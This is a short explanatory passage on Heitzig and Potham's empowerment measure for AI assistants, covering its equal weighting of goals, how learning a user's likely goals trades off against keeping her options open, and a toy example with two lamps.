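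### Power without a view

Keeping a user's options open helps her most if she eventually uses them. If she puts off her decision indefinitely, she gives something up every year to stay flexible and gets nothing from it. Heitzig and Potham's measure reduces this problem somewhat by giving less weight to goals that take longer to reach.

The measure also gives every goal on its list the same weight. An assistant could cut a user's career options from four to two, increase her choice of paint colours from two to eight, and report a net gain of 1 bit. She might not consider this a gain, even if she had no idea which career she wanted.

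Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI gradually learn which goals its user is likely to have and give those more weight. By adjusting how quickly it learns and forgets, a developer could set its behavior anywhere between only increasing the user's power and only pursuing her apparent goals. Fast learning would make the assistant more useful at first, but it might narrow the user's options before she had made up her mind.

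Even a little of this knowledge could help the user who has two lamps. Suppose one is a reading lamp and the other lights the porch. The assistant could buy one green panel and one blue one and connect both to the same lamp, which would then work under either sun. Her empowerment would be 1 bit whichever lamp the assistant chose, so it would have to find out which one she would miss.
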